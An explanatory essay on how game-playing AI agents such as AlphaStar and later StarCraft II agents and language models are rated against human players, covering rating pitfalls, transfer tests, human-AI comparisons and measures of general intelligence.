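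An agent's rating from blind single games could differ greatly from its rating from a long series. For example, an agent might beat grandmasters 80% of the time at first but have a weakness in its defence. After five games, a grandmaster finds the weakness and wins 80% of the games from then on. The agent's rating would be about 480 points above these players' in blind single games and about 480 points below theirs in a long series. A human with the same weakness would notice it after a few losses and start guarding against it, but each AlphaStar agent on the ladder was a fixed snapshot that learned nothing from its games.

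Tuomas Sandholm, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Gizmodo that AlphaStar was probably exploitable. He suggested letting people knowingly practise against it as a group for tens of thousands of games. His group had tested Libratus, its program for two-player poker, in a similar way. Top professionals couldn't beat it in 120,000 hands. Another team of strong players then analysed recordings of those hands by computer, and Libratus beat them too.

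The poker program Libratus is designed to play a strategy that is safe even if the opponent knows it. In rock-paper-scissors, such a strategy is to choose each option at random a third of the time, which nobody can beat in the long run. AlphaStar's league training also favors strategies of this kind, but Sandholm considered it less sophisticated in this respect than the poker programs.

His test would take much longer in StarCraft II, where a game lasts about ten minutes, than in poker, where a hand is over quickly. Twenty thousand games would take more than 3,300 hours, or eight weeks of full-time work for ten people. A smaller version is still useful. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, an agent for that simpler strategy game played the two highest-rated humans repeatedly on the public ladder, which gave them many chances to find a weakness. It won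 189 games and lost 67 against one of them, whom the community regards as the best player ever, and won 32 and lost 18 against the other.

### What one rating can't show

A rating assumes that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A will beat C even more often. This doesn't always hold in StarCraft II. An early attack may beat heavy investment in the economy, which beats heavy defense, which beats the early attack.

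Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time. All three win half their games overall, so they have the same rating, and the formula wrongly predicts 50% for every pairing. A's rating also depends on how common each opponent is. On a ladder with nine B's for every C, A would win 66% of its games and gain more than 200 points without playing any better.

Cycles like this were common in AlphaStar's training league. Vinyals and colleagues counted about three million in which each agent beat the next at least 70% of the time and at least one was an exploiter, an agent trained to find weaknesses. Only about 200 cycles consisted entirely of main agents, the kind that played on the ladder. This is reassuring about how strong the main agents are against each other, but we can't tell from it whether people form cycles with them.

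Another of their experiments shows that agents with similar ratings can differ in how reliably they beat older opponents. They trained one agent only against its latest self and another partly against older agents as well. The two had nearly the same rating, 1,519 and 1,540 on an internal scale, but the first had forgotten how to beat some of its old opponents. Its lowest win rate against any of its own earlier versions was 46%, compared with about 70% for the second agent.

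One remedy is to report the worst matchup next to the average. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023) defines an agent's robustness by its results against the opponent in a reference set that does best against it. In the example above, A has an average win rate of 50% and a worst-case win rate of 30%. This measure still averages over races and maps, so an agent that plays Zerg very badly against one particular attack could still appear robust. The measure also depends on having the right opponents in the set.

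### What players noticed

In his statement in the AlphaStar paper, TLO called the agent's play very fair and its control excellent and precise, but not beyond what a person could theoretically achieve. He found the agent better than people in some respects and worse in others. He told Rock Paper Shotgun that AlphaStar sometimes blew up its own units with an area-damage ability. He also thought the limits had improved its play. Before them, AlphaStar often relied on one kind of unit and a single perfectly executed attack, but he saw more varied strategies soon after DeepMind slowed it down.

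TLO worked with the team, so it matters that others also saw weaknesses. MaNa, who had lost to the December 2018 version, approved of the new limits in a statement that DeepMind published. But he said that as a professional he could "still spot some of the system's weaknesses".

People who came across AlphaStar by chance noticed odd behavior. Korzekwa describes one such game, played by Lowko, a Dutch streamer in the Masters league. Near the end, Lowko's opponent lifted its buildings into the air although it had clearly lost, and flew workers into his base to attack his units. Lowko won, and saw in the replay that his opponent had never used control groups, which almost all strong players use. In other replays, suspected AlphaStar accounts crowded their army into a dangerous narrow passage to chase one well-placed enemy.

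In *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* (2023), Huang, Wu and colleagues found from the official replays that grandmasters easily beat AlphaStar with uncommon strategies such as the Cannon Rush. In a Cannon Rush, a Protoss player secretly builds Photon Cannons, defensive turrets, next to the enemy's base in the first minutes. Scouting would reveal them in time, but AlphaStar rarely scouted effectively.

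AlphaStar's developers had prepared for the Cannon Rush. They tested the main agents against 17 opponents, each trained to follow a particular human strategy, and one of them used a Cannon Rush. The main agents improved against these opponents as training went on. Apparently a program's Cannon Rush wasn't a good enough substitute for a grandmaster's. Dave Churchill, who researches StarCraft programs at Memorial University of Newfoundland, also named unfamiliar strategies as a weakness. He told Scientific American in 2019 that AlphaStar was the strongest StarCraft program so far but not close to a world champion.

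### Agents tested against people since then

Other groups have trained AlphaStar-like agents with much less hardware. *TStarBot-X* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent from the Chinese company Tencent, and *SCC* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2020) describes StarCraft Commander, from the Beijing company inspir.ai. Huang and colleagues, also at Tencent, built ROA-Star. None of the three agents played on the official ladder in these tests. Han and colleagues explain that this requires Blizzard's permission, and Wang and colleagues didn't have access either, so the researchers invited people to play against the agents.

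| Agent | Matchup | Human opponents | Games won and lost by the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| TStarBot-X | Zerg against Zerg | Two Masters players | 11–0, 13–0 |
| | | Two grandmasters | 7–0, 4–1 |
| SCC | Terran against Terran | Four players rated 3,800, 5,000, 5,500 and 5,200 | 5–0, 4–1, 3–2, 5–0 |
| | | Professionals TIME and TooDming | 2–0, 2–0 |
| ROA-Star | Protoss against Protoss | Amateurs | 20–0 |
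| | | Professionals herO, Jieshi, Cyan and MacSed | 3–2, 10–10, 12–8, 10–10 |

TStarBot-X has the most lopsided record, 35 wins and one loss, but its opponents had handicaps. Neither Masters player specialised in Zerg. The agent saw the whole map without a camera, and it trained only on the map it was made for. But its average of 232 actions a minute was ordinary, and it had a lag of 134 to 179 milliseconds on top of the delays it chose itself. The grandmaster who won the one game it lost said it was bad at multitasking, much as TLO had found with AlphaStar.

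SCC also used the raw interface and played on a single map. Its developers report that its average speed rose during training to about 400 actions a minute, with peaks below 1,000. These conditions were closer to those of AlphaStar's December 2018 matches than to the ladder test. In some of the test games, Wang and colleagues asked the players to try "cheese", risky surprise attacks that win quickly if the opponent isn't ready, and they report that SCC coped well. They credit a training method that made some of SCC's sparring partners specialise in one such attack.

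SCC beat the two professionals, both champions, at a live event in June 2020. Its four straight wins could still be luck. Three different versions of SCC played, which made it harder for the professionals to learn from one game to the next. In the match against TIME, SCC won with large numbers of Vikings, aircraft that can land and fight on the ground. People seldom play this way, and some players began to copy it.

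In principle, the ratings of SCC's four test opponents can be used to place it on the ladder scale. Its 3–2 result against the player rated 5,500 suggests a rating of about 5,640, but with only five games, the margin of error is roughly 640 points either way. SCC's two 5–0 results, like AlphaStar's perfect record against Terran, set no upper limit on the agent's rating.

ROA-Star's test comes closest to what Sandholm asked for, because three of the four professionals played it 20 times each. Huang and colleagues had also tried to fix the weakness they saw in AlphaStar's replays by teaching ROA-Star to scout. An extra network guesses what the opponent is hiding, and every 30 seconds during training the agent earns a reward if new information has made the guess more accurate. They also gave their exploiters particular strategies to pursue, because exploiters in their copy of AlphaStar gradually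 stopped finding weaknesses as the main agent improved.

ROA-Star's 35 wins and 30 losses against professionals don't support Huang and colleagues' description of the result as superhuman. That is a win rate of 54%, with a margin of 12 points either way. In rating terms, ROA-Star could be anywhere from about 120 points weaker than these players to 230 points stronger. Its four opponents ranked 2nd (herO), 19th, 25th and 39th among Protoss professionals, and herO played only five games. Playing about evenly with people who had 20 games to look for weaknesses is still a better result than AlphaStar's ladder games could show. The order of the results would matter too. If ROA-Star had won eight of its first ten games against Jieshi and two of the last ten, the score would still be 10–10, but Jieshi would have learned to beat it.

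The Chinese company SenseTime says its agent DI-star "reached parity with top professional players in multiple games". Zhou Hang, an eight-time Chinese StarCraft II champion who works for SenseTime, says this took only five weeks of training.

ROA-Star, from 2023, appears to have the strongest published result against professionals, and it is level with them in one matchup. AlphaStar's 2019 ratings still cover more of the game, with all three races on four maps. Neither result shows the limit of current methods, since researchers have mostly turned to language models and stopped inviting professionals. *LLMs Are Not Good Strategists, Yet Memory-Enhanced Agency Boosts Reasoning* tested its agent against the built-in AI. *Orak* reports Elo scores from matches between seven language models, with no human players, so the scores can rank the models but can't be converted into ladder ratings.

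A laboratory could rate an agent on the human ladder's scale without Blizzard's help by inviting players with established ratings and applying the rating formula to the results. It should rate the agent separately against people who have not played it before and against returning opponents, because the gap between the two ratings would show how much people learn about the agent.

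## Testing whether skill carries over to new tasks

A high score on a practised task can come from different kinds of learning. Suppose one *BuildMarines* agent has memorised a sequence of commands that builds a Supply Depot and a Barracks at fixed spots, while another checks its minerals and looks for free ground before it builds. If every game starts from the same position, both might make 120 marines each time, and more test games wouldn't reveal the difference. If the base were moved to the other side of the map, the first agent would try to build at the old spots and make no marines, while the second would still make about 120.

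A test like this is *out-of-distribution*, meaning its situations differ from those the agent trained on. Few of the StarCraft II scores in the earlier sections come from such tests. Even AlphaStar's ladder games were not played on the maps that were new that season.

### Five changes StarCraft II allows

The map editor lets a researcher change one thing and leave the rest of the task alone.

| Change | What a person should keep | What would count as failure in an agent |
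|---|---|---|
| New map | Build orders, unit control and the habit of scouting, but not memorised attack routes | It attacks where the enemy base stood on the old map |
| Different number or type of units | The plan, such as splitting up to cover more ground | It leaves the extra units idle or moves them all together |
| Altered unit strengths | Unit control, with new tactics after a fight or two | It keeps running from Banelings that no longer do damage |
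| Another mini-game | Use of the camera, selecting, moving and attacking | It does no better than an untrained agent |
| Another race | Economic sense, scouting and knowledge from playing against that race | It can't produce its first soldiers |

People also lose some skill when the task changes, most of all when they switch race. TLO, a Zerg player, was weaker with Protoss but still a grandmaster. AlphaStar can't be compared with him on switching race, because DeepMind trained a separate agent for each one.

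The raw score on the new task can mislead in either direction, since the change may make the task harder or easier. A better measure compares the transferred score with the score of a learner who practised the new version directly:

$$\text{skill kept} = \frac{\text{transferred} - \text{untrained}}{\text{practised on new version} - \text{untrained}}$$

Suppose an agent trained with two marines collects 196 shards with two and 210 with five. If an untrained agent collects 30 with five marines and an agent trained with five collects 330, the first agent has kept only 60% of the skill that training with five provides (180/300), even though its score rose. For people, the comparison group would be others who had spent the same number of hours on the five-marine version.

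Researchers also have to decide how much learning to allow during the test. A person can learn from the first lost fight, while an agent with frozen weights and no memory between games would keep repeating the mistake. Scoring only the first attempt measures how much skill carries over, and letting people and agents practise on the new version measures how quickly they adapt. A study can report both.

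### The relational agent with extra marines

Zambaldi and colleagues ran such a test on *CollectMineralShards*, where their relational agent had scored only slightly higher than a control without the relational module. They took agents trained with two marines and gave them five, without further training. They reasoned that an agent that coordinates marines as separate units should still perform well, because extra marines only change how to divide the work.

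The relational agent's best training run scored higher with five marines than the control agent did, but results varied a lot between runs, and the advantage shrank in larger networks. Zambaldi and colleagues concluded that the effect needs more study. They published the scores for 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10 marines as a bar chart without the numbers, so the difference is hard to quantify. Each bar averages the ten best runs out of roughly 100 experiments per mini-game. It is unclear whether they picked those ten by their scores on the original levels or on the altered ones. Picking them by the altered levels would inflate both agents' scores.

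The module helped far more in Box-World, a puzzle the same researchers invented. The player walks around a small room, picks up coloured keys and opens boxes with matching locks. Most boxes hold another key, and one holds a gem. Opening a wrong box makes the level unsolvable. The agents trained on levels where the gem was one to four boxes away, and Zambaldi and colleagues tested them on levels unlike any in training.

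| Levels | Solved with the module | Solved without it |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training | over 98% | under 75% |
| 6 boxes to the gem | over 88% | 5% |
| 8 or 10 boxes | over 88% | 0% |
| Key and lock pairs never needed in training | 97% | 13% |

On the practised levels, the control agent looks like a somewhat weaker version of the relational agent, but its results on the longer levels suggest that it learned something quite different. The relational agent applies the same comparison to every key and lock, so it can solve a chain of ten boxes by repeating that step more times.

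It isn't clear why StarCraft II showed so little of this. One possible reason is that the network divides the StarCraft screen into only 64 cells, so two marines can end up in the same cell, while keys and locks in Box-World are easier to tell apart. The change to the StarCraft task may also have been too small to reveal a difference between the agents.

### Children and programs in an unfamiliar arena

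A StarCraft II study could copy the design of *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues, 2022). The Animal-AI Environment is a simulated 3D arena in which a player earns points by navigating walls, ramps and deadly zones to reach "fruit" before time runs out. Its 300 tasks mostly come from experiments on animals. In a 2019 competition, developers knew the arena and every object that could appear in it, but the organisers kept the tasks secret.

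Voudouris and colleagues compared 30 of the competition's programs, mostly trained by reinforcement learning, with 52 children aged 6 to 10. The children watched a two-minute video and could repeat some tutorial rounds as often as they liked. Both groups then attempted 40 tasks, four from each of ten levels, which ranged from fetching visible food to using objects as tools.

Out of a maximum of 1, the children averaged 0.61 and the programs 0.34. The best program scored 0.49. The two groups did about equally well on the two easiest levels, food retrieval and simple choices, but the children did significantly better on the other eight. They were far ahead, for example, at finding food behind obstacles and at remembering that food still exists after it rolls out of sight. Tool use was hard for everybody, but at least six children solved each of the 40 tasks.

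In one comparison that is especially easy to copy, the researchers gave the walls and floor of a simple food-finding task odd colours. This should make no difference, but the programs' scores changed sharply, which suggests that the programs had relied on features irrelevant to the task. In StarCraft II, changing the ground texture would test an agent that sees rendered images. An agent that gets feature layers without the texture would be unaffected, so testing it would require a different harmless change, such as a mirrored map.

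The measured gap between the children and the programs may be somewhat too large. Of 107 children with at least partial data, 59 finished all 40 tasks, and those who stopped early were probably not the best players. Children also got twice as long per task as the programs, to allow for their slower reactions, and had years of experience with real walls and food. On the other hand, the researchers removed programs that couldn't manage the easiest level, as they did with children. The programs date from 2019, so the result is weak evidence about current models.

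### Tasks with a rule and tasks that only look like them

An agent can also do well on new examples of a task without having found the rule, because rules produce statistical patterns that the agent can learn instead. Kumar, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023) separated learning the rule from learning these patterns in *Disentangling Abstraction from Statistical Pattern Matching in Human and Machine Learning*. Players saw a 7-by-7 grid of covered tiles and had to uncover all the red ones while uncovering as few blue ones as possible. The red tiles followed one of eight rules, such as forming a symmetrical pattern.

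For each rule, the researchers also made look-alike boards, which they call *metamers*. They trained a network to guess one hidden tile from the other 48. Then they started from a random board and redrew every tile 20 times according to the network's guesses, one pass over the board at a time. The metamers had about the same number of red tiles as the originals, and about as many neighbouring tiles of the same colour, but no rule had produced them.

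People did better on the boards with a rule than on the look-alikes, while the reinforcement-learning agents did slightly better on the look-alikes. People beat the agents on the boards with a rule, and the agents beat people on the look-alikes. This crossover is stronger evidence than a single gap would be, because if the agents were just weaker players, or had a worse interface, they should have lost on both kinds of board.

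The result applies to the agents Kumar and colleagues tested, which were small compared with today's language models, and doesn't show that neural networks in general can't learn rules. The agents trained separately on each kind of board, while people got only a short prompt and relied on what they already knew about shapes. A network also made the look-alikes, so they may contain patterns that are easy for networks to learn.

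In StarCraft II, a researcher could hide mineral shards in the fog of war. On half of the maps, the shards on the right would mirror those on the left. The other maps would have the same number of shards with similar spacing, but no symmetry. A person who finds a cluster at the top left should soon learn to check the top right. Suppose people averaged 150 shards on the mirrored maps and 120 on the others, while an agent averaged 140 on both. The agent's overall average would be higher than people's, even though it never used the symmetry.

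### What StarCraft practice does for people

People might also carry over something more general than a strategy. Glass, Maddox and Love tested this in *Real-Time Strategy Game Training* (2013). They recruited 72 women who played video games for less than two hours a week and had them play for 40 hours. Some played one of two versions of StarCraft, and the rest played The Sims, a game about running a household. All took a set of psychological tests before and after the training.

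The StarCraft players improved more than the Sims players on the tests of *cognitive flexibility*, the ability to switch between tasks and keep several things in mind. The gain was large for those who played the version that required more rapid switching between sources of information. This suggests that the switching contributed to the gain, and not just the hours spent on a computer game.

The study is small for such a broad claim. With about 24 people per group, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. Small studies that find an effect also tend to overestimate its size. The tests took place around the training period, so the results can't show how long the benefit lasts or whether it helps anyone at work.

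An agent whose only outputs are StarCraft commands couldn't take these tests. The closest equivalent would be to check whether an agent trained on StarCraft II learns a different game faster than one that starts untrained.

### People and current models on unfamiliar games

Language models can attempt a game they have never seen, and their results have changed quickly. Julian Togelius of New York University and his colleagues wrote that when a language model faces an unseen game, "the result is almost certain failure", according to Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games*. Results from early 2026 supported this claim. In February, *AI GameStore* published scores for 106 people and seven models on 100 small games adapted from popular ones. People played each game for two minutes. Although the game paused while the models computed their moves, the best model reached only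 8.5% of the median human score.

For puzzle games, this is now out of date. ARC-AGI-3, a test run by the ARC Prize Foundation, is a set of turn-based games on a coloured grid. Players get no instructions, so they have to work out the rules and the goal. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the best verified score as 0.51% at the test's launch in March and 7.78% in July. In November, ARC Prize listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%.

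The score measures how many actions a player needs compared with people who are new to the game. If people needed $h$ actions on a level and the model needed $a$, the model gets $(h/a)^2$, up to 115%, or zero if it doesn't finish the level. A model that takes twice as many actions as people gets 25%. The score for the whole game is capped at 100%.

The human figure comes from ten members of the public per game. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the test, uses the middle performer among those who completed the level, or the slower of the middle two when their number is even. If only four of the ten finish a level, the model has to match the third best of them, a standard the average participant would not meet.

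ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives more detail on results from September. In the standard setup, the model keeps only the notes it writes, and GPT-6 Astra scored at most 62.7%. When it could also keep its hidden reasoning from one move to the next, it scored 99.9%. With this second setup, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that the 100% for GPT-6.2 also used the second setup.

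People remember what they were thinking a moment ago, so the second setup seems closer to how people take the test. ARC Prize still believes that a future general AI should be able to pass with the standard setup. Earlier models had the same problem. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed much of GPT-5.6 Sol's low score to lost reasoning and the way the test handled long histories.

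The way the games were presented may also have hidden some of the models' ability. *DiG-bench* (2026) rebuilt the logic of five of these games as short strings of text. Gemini 3.1 Pro, an older Google model, cleared every level of these versions, and people no longer finished in fewer steps than the model. The text versions weren't exact copies, because some of the original puzzles depend on spatial layout.

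Han, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *VISTA*, went back to AI GameStore with GPT-5.6 Sol and software that lets the model look again at any earlier screen. On the ten public games, where the median person scores 100, three runs scored 120, 149 and 140. The games were online before the model came out, and the researchers say they can't rule out that they were in its training data. The score is also a geometric mean, which one game can distort. A model that matched the median person in nine games and scored 29 times the median in the tenth would get 140.

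#### Learning from the first win

*Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compares people with language models and ordinary reinforcement learning on simple grid games whose rules players had to discover. The 32 people, who played inside a brain scanner, solved 75% of the levels. The best of eight language models, DeepSeek V3.2, solved 65%, and a deep reinforcement-learning agent solved 28%. The percentages aren't strictly comparable, because people had 60 seconds per level and then moved on, while a model had to win a level twice before it could continue.

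After a first win, people needed a median of 32 steps to win the same level again, and the language models needed 45 to 88. Some models replayed their winning route, like the memorised routine in the *BuildMarines* example, even when they had already described a shorter one in their notes. The larger models did this less, and the DeepSeek models hardly at all.

Median scores can also hide how much people differ. In *Language and Experience* (2025), which used similar games, the median participant solved nine of ten games and the researchers' model solved all ten. In one game that rewarded systematically trying combinations of objects, a quarter of the people were about as efficient as the model, while 40% solved fewer than two of the four levels.

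Epoch AI, a research group, tested whether models improve with practice by having them play part of the board game Earthborne Rangers 30 times, with instructions to take notes and learn from their mistakes. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 showed no improvement and stayed far below an expert's score of 20 out of 21. Since GPT-6 Astra, Epoch AI has seen average scores above the median person's and occasional scores at the level of the best people. A high score doesn't by itself show that a model improves between playthroughs, so the learning curve still matters.

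It is less clear how well skill carries over to longer and faster games. *Game2Player* (2026) reports that the strongest commercial models got about 60% of the way through its tasks in ordinary downloadable games. Togelius and his colleagues propose a harder test, in which a model would have to be able to win any of the top 100 games on Steam or the iOS App Store, without training on them, in about the time a person would need.

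## What the results say about general intelligence

"General intelligence" has two meanings. Psychologists usually mean *g*, which summarises the tendency of people who do well on one mental test to do well on others. AI researchers usually mean breadth, or how many kinds of task a single system can handle. Skill at video games is fairly good evidence of *g* in people. An agent's StarCraft II rank is poor evidence of breadth. It is no evidence of *g*, because *g* describes differences within a group of people.

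### How psychologists obtain g

The psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on some mental tests usually did well on the rest. He explained this with one hidden factor behind all the scores, as Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021) describe in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*.

Suppose researchers give a large group three tests. Vocabulary correlates with puzzles at 0.56 and with arithmetic at 0.48, and puzzles correlate with arithmetic at 0.42. If a single factor produces all three correlations, each one is the product of the two tests' *loadings*, where a loading is a test's own correlation with the factor. The loading of vocabulary is then

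$$\sqrt{\frac{0.56 \times 0.48}{0.42}} = 0.8,$$

and the others are 0.7 for puzzles and 0.6 for arithmetic. Squaring a loading gives the share of the differences between people that the factor accounts for, which is 64% for vocabulary and 36% for arithmetic. Real data never fit this perfectly, so researchers also check how far off the products are.

In modern theories, *g* sits above broad abilities such as reasoning, knowledge, memory and speed, which sit above dozens of narrow skills. According to *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025), nearly all major IQ tests now follow this model.

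If everyone in a group had identical abilities, there would be no differences to correlate and so no *g*, however clever they were. Test designers also leave out questions that everybody or nobody can answer, because such questions don't separate people. *g* is therefore a poor guide to abilities that almost all people share but programs often lack, such as knowing that food still exists after it rolls out of sight.

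### Video games and g in people

In *Intelligence and video games*, Quiroga, Diaz and colleagues tested 134 students on ten commercial games, including Space Invaders, the team shooter Splatoon and the puzzle game Hook. Over 90% of the students didn't know the games. The students also took six standard tests of reasoning, spatial ability and speed. The researchers estimated one general factor from the game scores and another from the test scores, and the two factors correlated at 0.79.

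Even in people, a single game is a rough measure of *g*. The best reasoning test correlated with individual games at between 0.19 and 0.60. These correlations should be lower than the one between the factors, because a factor averages out much of what is peculiar to each game. If a game has a loading of 0.6 and a test a loading of 0.7, a correlation of 0.79 between the factors implies a correlation of only 0.6 × 0.79 × 0.7 = 0.33 between that game and that test.

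An earlier study by the same group found a correlation of 0.93, but it used brain-training games that resemble test questions. The 0.79 is also somewhat uncertain, because an ordinary correlation of that size in 134 people could plausibly be anywhere from 0.72 to 0.85, and a correlation between two estimated factors is less certain still. Two of the games were too hard at first, so some students played different versions of them.

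StarCraft II would have been a poor choice for this study because Quiroga and colleagues wanted games that are moderately complex, keep presenting new problems and don't depend mainly on hand skill. StarCraft II professionals rehearse openings for years and give hundreds of commands a minute.

League of Legends, in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base, is more like StarCraft II. In *Exploring the relationship between video game expertise and fluid intelligence*, Kokkinakis, Cowling and colleagues (2017) tested 56 experienced players. Their rank correlated at 0.44 (margin of error 0.24 to 0.60) with scores on a test of *fluid intelligence*, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. That correlation accounts for only about a fifth of the differences in rank. Rank didn't correlate with scores on a test of reading emotions from people's eyes, so this kind of social skill doesn't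 explain the result.

Kokkinakis and colleagues also found that in League of Legends and the similar Dota 2, players aged 22 to 27 had higher ratings than both younger and older players. Raw scores for fluid intelligence peak at about the same age. In two shooting games, the youngest group did just as well as the middle one. These results fit the theory, but they're weak evidence, because 25-year-olds have also had more years to practise than 15-year-olds.

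Quiroga and colleagues cite a 1989 study of the game Space Fortress in which the correlation between performance and an intelligence test rose from 0.28 to 0.68 as people practiced over successive sessions. Kokkinakis and colleagues describe the same study as showing that IQ predicted how fast people learned, not how well they started. If that's right, a person's rank indicates intelligence partly because other players had similar amounts of practice.

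### Why the link breaks for a program

Suppose StarCraft II rank correlates with fluid intelligence at 0.44, as League of Legends rank does. A person who ranks above 99.8% of players is about 2.9 standard deviations above the average player, so the best guess for their fluid intelligence is 0.44 × 2.9, or about 1.3 standard deviations above the average player's. That is 19 points on an IQ scale. The same calculation gives 19 points for AlphaStar, which also ranked above 99.8% of players but can't attempt IQ questions.

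A person's StarCraft II rank can indicate their general intelligence because people have similar brains and upbringings, and use the same memory, attention and reasoning for the game as for everything else. An agent can reach the same rank in other ways, such as through 1,100 years of play, so its rank doesn't show that it can do other things well.

Broad ability also doesn't guarantee skill at StarCraft. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solves unfamiliar puzzle games in fewer moves than most people, and it can do mathematics and write software. It ranked first among language models tested on the original StarCraft in real time, but none of them played above beginner level.

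*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) points out that psychological tests assume test-takers come from a population of human adults, but AI systems don't share people's evolution, development or mental structure. A person who passes a bar exam can almost certainly follow a simple conversation, so nobody needs to test for that, but researchers have to test a program for both abilities.

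Calculating a new *g* from a mixed group of people and programs wouldn't solve the problem because, as Hernández-Orallo and colleagues point out, a researcher can copy a program at will. Enough copies of one unusual, specialized program would change the correlations so much that the people and other programs would look like outliers.

### Measuring one agent's generality

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues propose a measure that needs only one agent and a difficulty for each task. Let $\psi(h)$ be the share of tasks of difficulty $h$ that the agent solves. Its *capability* is the area under this curve:

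$$\Psi = \int_0^\infty \psi(h)\,dh.$$

An agent that solves everything up to difficulty 2 and nothing harder has a capability of 2. Many other curves have the same area, so a second quantity, the *spread*, measures how far the curve is from such a clean step:

$$S = \sqrt{2M - \Psi^2}, \qquad M = \int_0^\infty h\,\psi(h)\,dh.$$

*Generality* is $1/S$. A clean step has a spread of zero and therefore infinite generality.

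An invented test has 40 tasks, with five StarCraft II battles and five puzzles at each of four levels of difficulty. The specialist wins every battle and fails every puzzle.

| Difficulty | Tasks solved by the all-rounder | Tasks solved by the specialist |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| 1 to 2 | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| 2 to 3 | 2 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| 3 to 4 | 0 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Total | 20 of 40 | 20 of 40 |

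Both agents have a capability of 2. $M$ is the sum, over all difficulty bands, of the middle of the band times the share of tasks solved. For the all-rounder, this is 0.5 × 1 + 1.5 × 0.8 + 2.5 × 0.2 = 2.2, so the spread is $\sqrt{4.4 - 4} \approx 0.63$ and the generality is about 1.6. For the specialist, $M$ is 4, the spread is $\sqrt{8 - 4} = 2$ and the generality is 0.5. The specialist's gap shows up in these results even though the calculation uses no information about which tasks are battles.

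An agent's generality score depends on the choice of tasks. On a test made up only of battles, an agent specialized in battles could solve every task up to some difficulty and none beyond it, and would then count as perfectly general. A high generality score on StarCraft II tasks means only that the agent doesn't tend to fail easier StarCraft II tasks while solving harder ones.

How general an agent seems also depends on whose results define difficulty. Pulling ten wounded marines out of a fight at once is very hard for a person and easy for a program, while noticing that a plan has failed is often easier for the person. If researchers rank tasks by how many people solve them, a program may fail easy tasks and pass hard ones, which lowers its measured generality. Ranking tasks by how many programs succeed may make people look uneven instead. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues prefer scales that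 don't depend on anyone's results, such as the number of smells a rat must remember in a memory test. It's hard to see an equivalent for a whole match of StarCraft II.

People don't always do better than programs. In one test, 48 people and 12 simple programs completed series of letters. Two programs that looked for regular steps through the alphabet did very well overall but were less general than most of the people, because they solved some hard series and missed easy ones with a different pattern. On another set of tasks, built for reinforcement learning, people and programs had similar capability, and the programs were more general.

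A maze test shows how generality differs from *g*. Among 496 people, no single factor explained more than about 12% of the variation in results, so the group had no strong general factor. Some individuals were still very general, in that they solved nearly all the mazes up to a certain difficulty and few beyond it.

### Can one game show human-level intelligence?

Canaan and colleagues argue that a program's success in one game can't reveal how it would do in others, because there are so many possible games and so many ways to build a program that plays them. They add that a completely fair contest would require a machine that is practically a flesh-and-blood human, because any remaining difference in senses, emotions or experience might favour one side.

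They also describe how attempts to make a match fair can become absurd. If a chess program may try out moves before choosing one, perhaps the person should get a spare board to do the same, and a library of openings if the program has one. Taken to the extreme, this reasoning gives the person the program itself as an aid, and one algorithm plays both sides. Banning whatever looks unfair doesn't work either, because everything a program does is calculation, so critics could object to any of it and no win would count.

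Skill at a single game is weak evidence of general intelligence. Canaan and colleagues write that people once treated chess as a representative measure of intelligence. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, mostly by searching through moves very fast, but it couldn't play anything else. According to the researcher Gary Marcus, DeepMind's Go programs couldn't adapt to variations of Go without further training, although people tend to assume that whoever plays a game brilliantly is also competent at similar things.

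A completely fair comparison between people and agents is probably impossible, but partial comparisons can still show which abilities a task requires. AlphaStar reached grandmaster level with at most 264 actions a minute, so that rank doesn't require a faster rate. Changing one condition at a time, such as the camera or the use of human replays, shows how much the agent relies on it. Canaan and colleagues accept that unfair results can be valuable, and note that after a program wins, researchers usually make it less dependent on human knowledge, huge amounts of practice or fast reactions.

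DeepMind's reasons for using StarCraft II don't require one game to measure general intelligence. The 2017 SC2LE paper gives six practical reasons, such as a clear measure of success and a supply of strong players. The AlphaStar paper presents the game as a stepping stone to real-world problems in which many agents compete and cooperate. Korzekwa, an outside observer, thinks DeepMind picked StarCraft II mostly because it's popular and hard for AI. Because the game is popular, many people understand how difficult it is.

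Testing agents on more games helps, but it doesn't settle whether they have general intelligence. ARC Prize defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Its researchers had expected people to keep solving new games in fewer actions than AI systems. GPT-6 Astra then overtook the typical person in ARC-AGI-3, but ARC Prize still didn't call it AGI, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most of life.

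*AI GameStore* samples from many human games on the grounds that people invent games to practise skills they need elsewhere. But its first 100 games had to be playable within a few minutes and require little game-specific knowledge, and StarCraft II meets neither condition. A large collection of short games therefore tests breadth but leaves out long games in which the benefit of an early decision comes ten minutes later.

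### Did AlphaStar plan?

Korzekwa concludes from AlphaStar's wins that either AI can plan for the long term, balance priorities and develop effective tactics, or some tasks that seem to need these abilities don't, at least not at a high level. Both are interesting, but the first would be a much bigger achievement.

AlphaStar's wins alone can't show how much of the planning was its own. It spent early income on workers, which looks like planning because it gives up soldiers now for a larger army later. But AlphaStar depended heavily on human games, so it could have learned to do this without learning why it works. Human players may have done much of the planning that AlphaStar then reproduced and refined.

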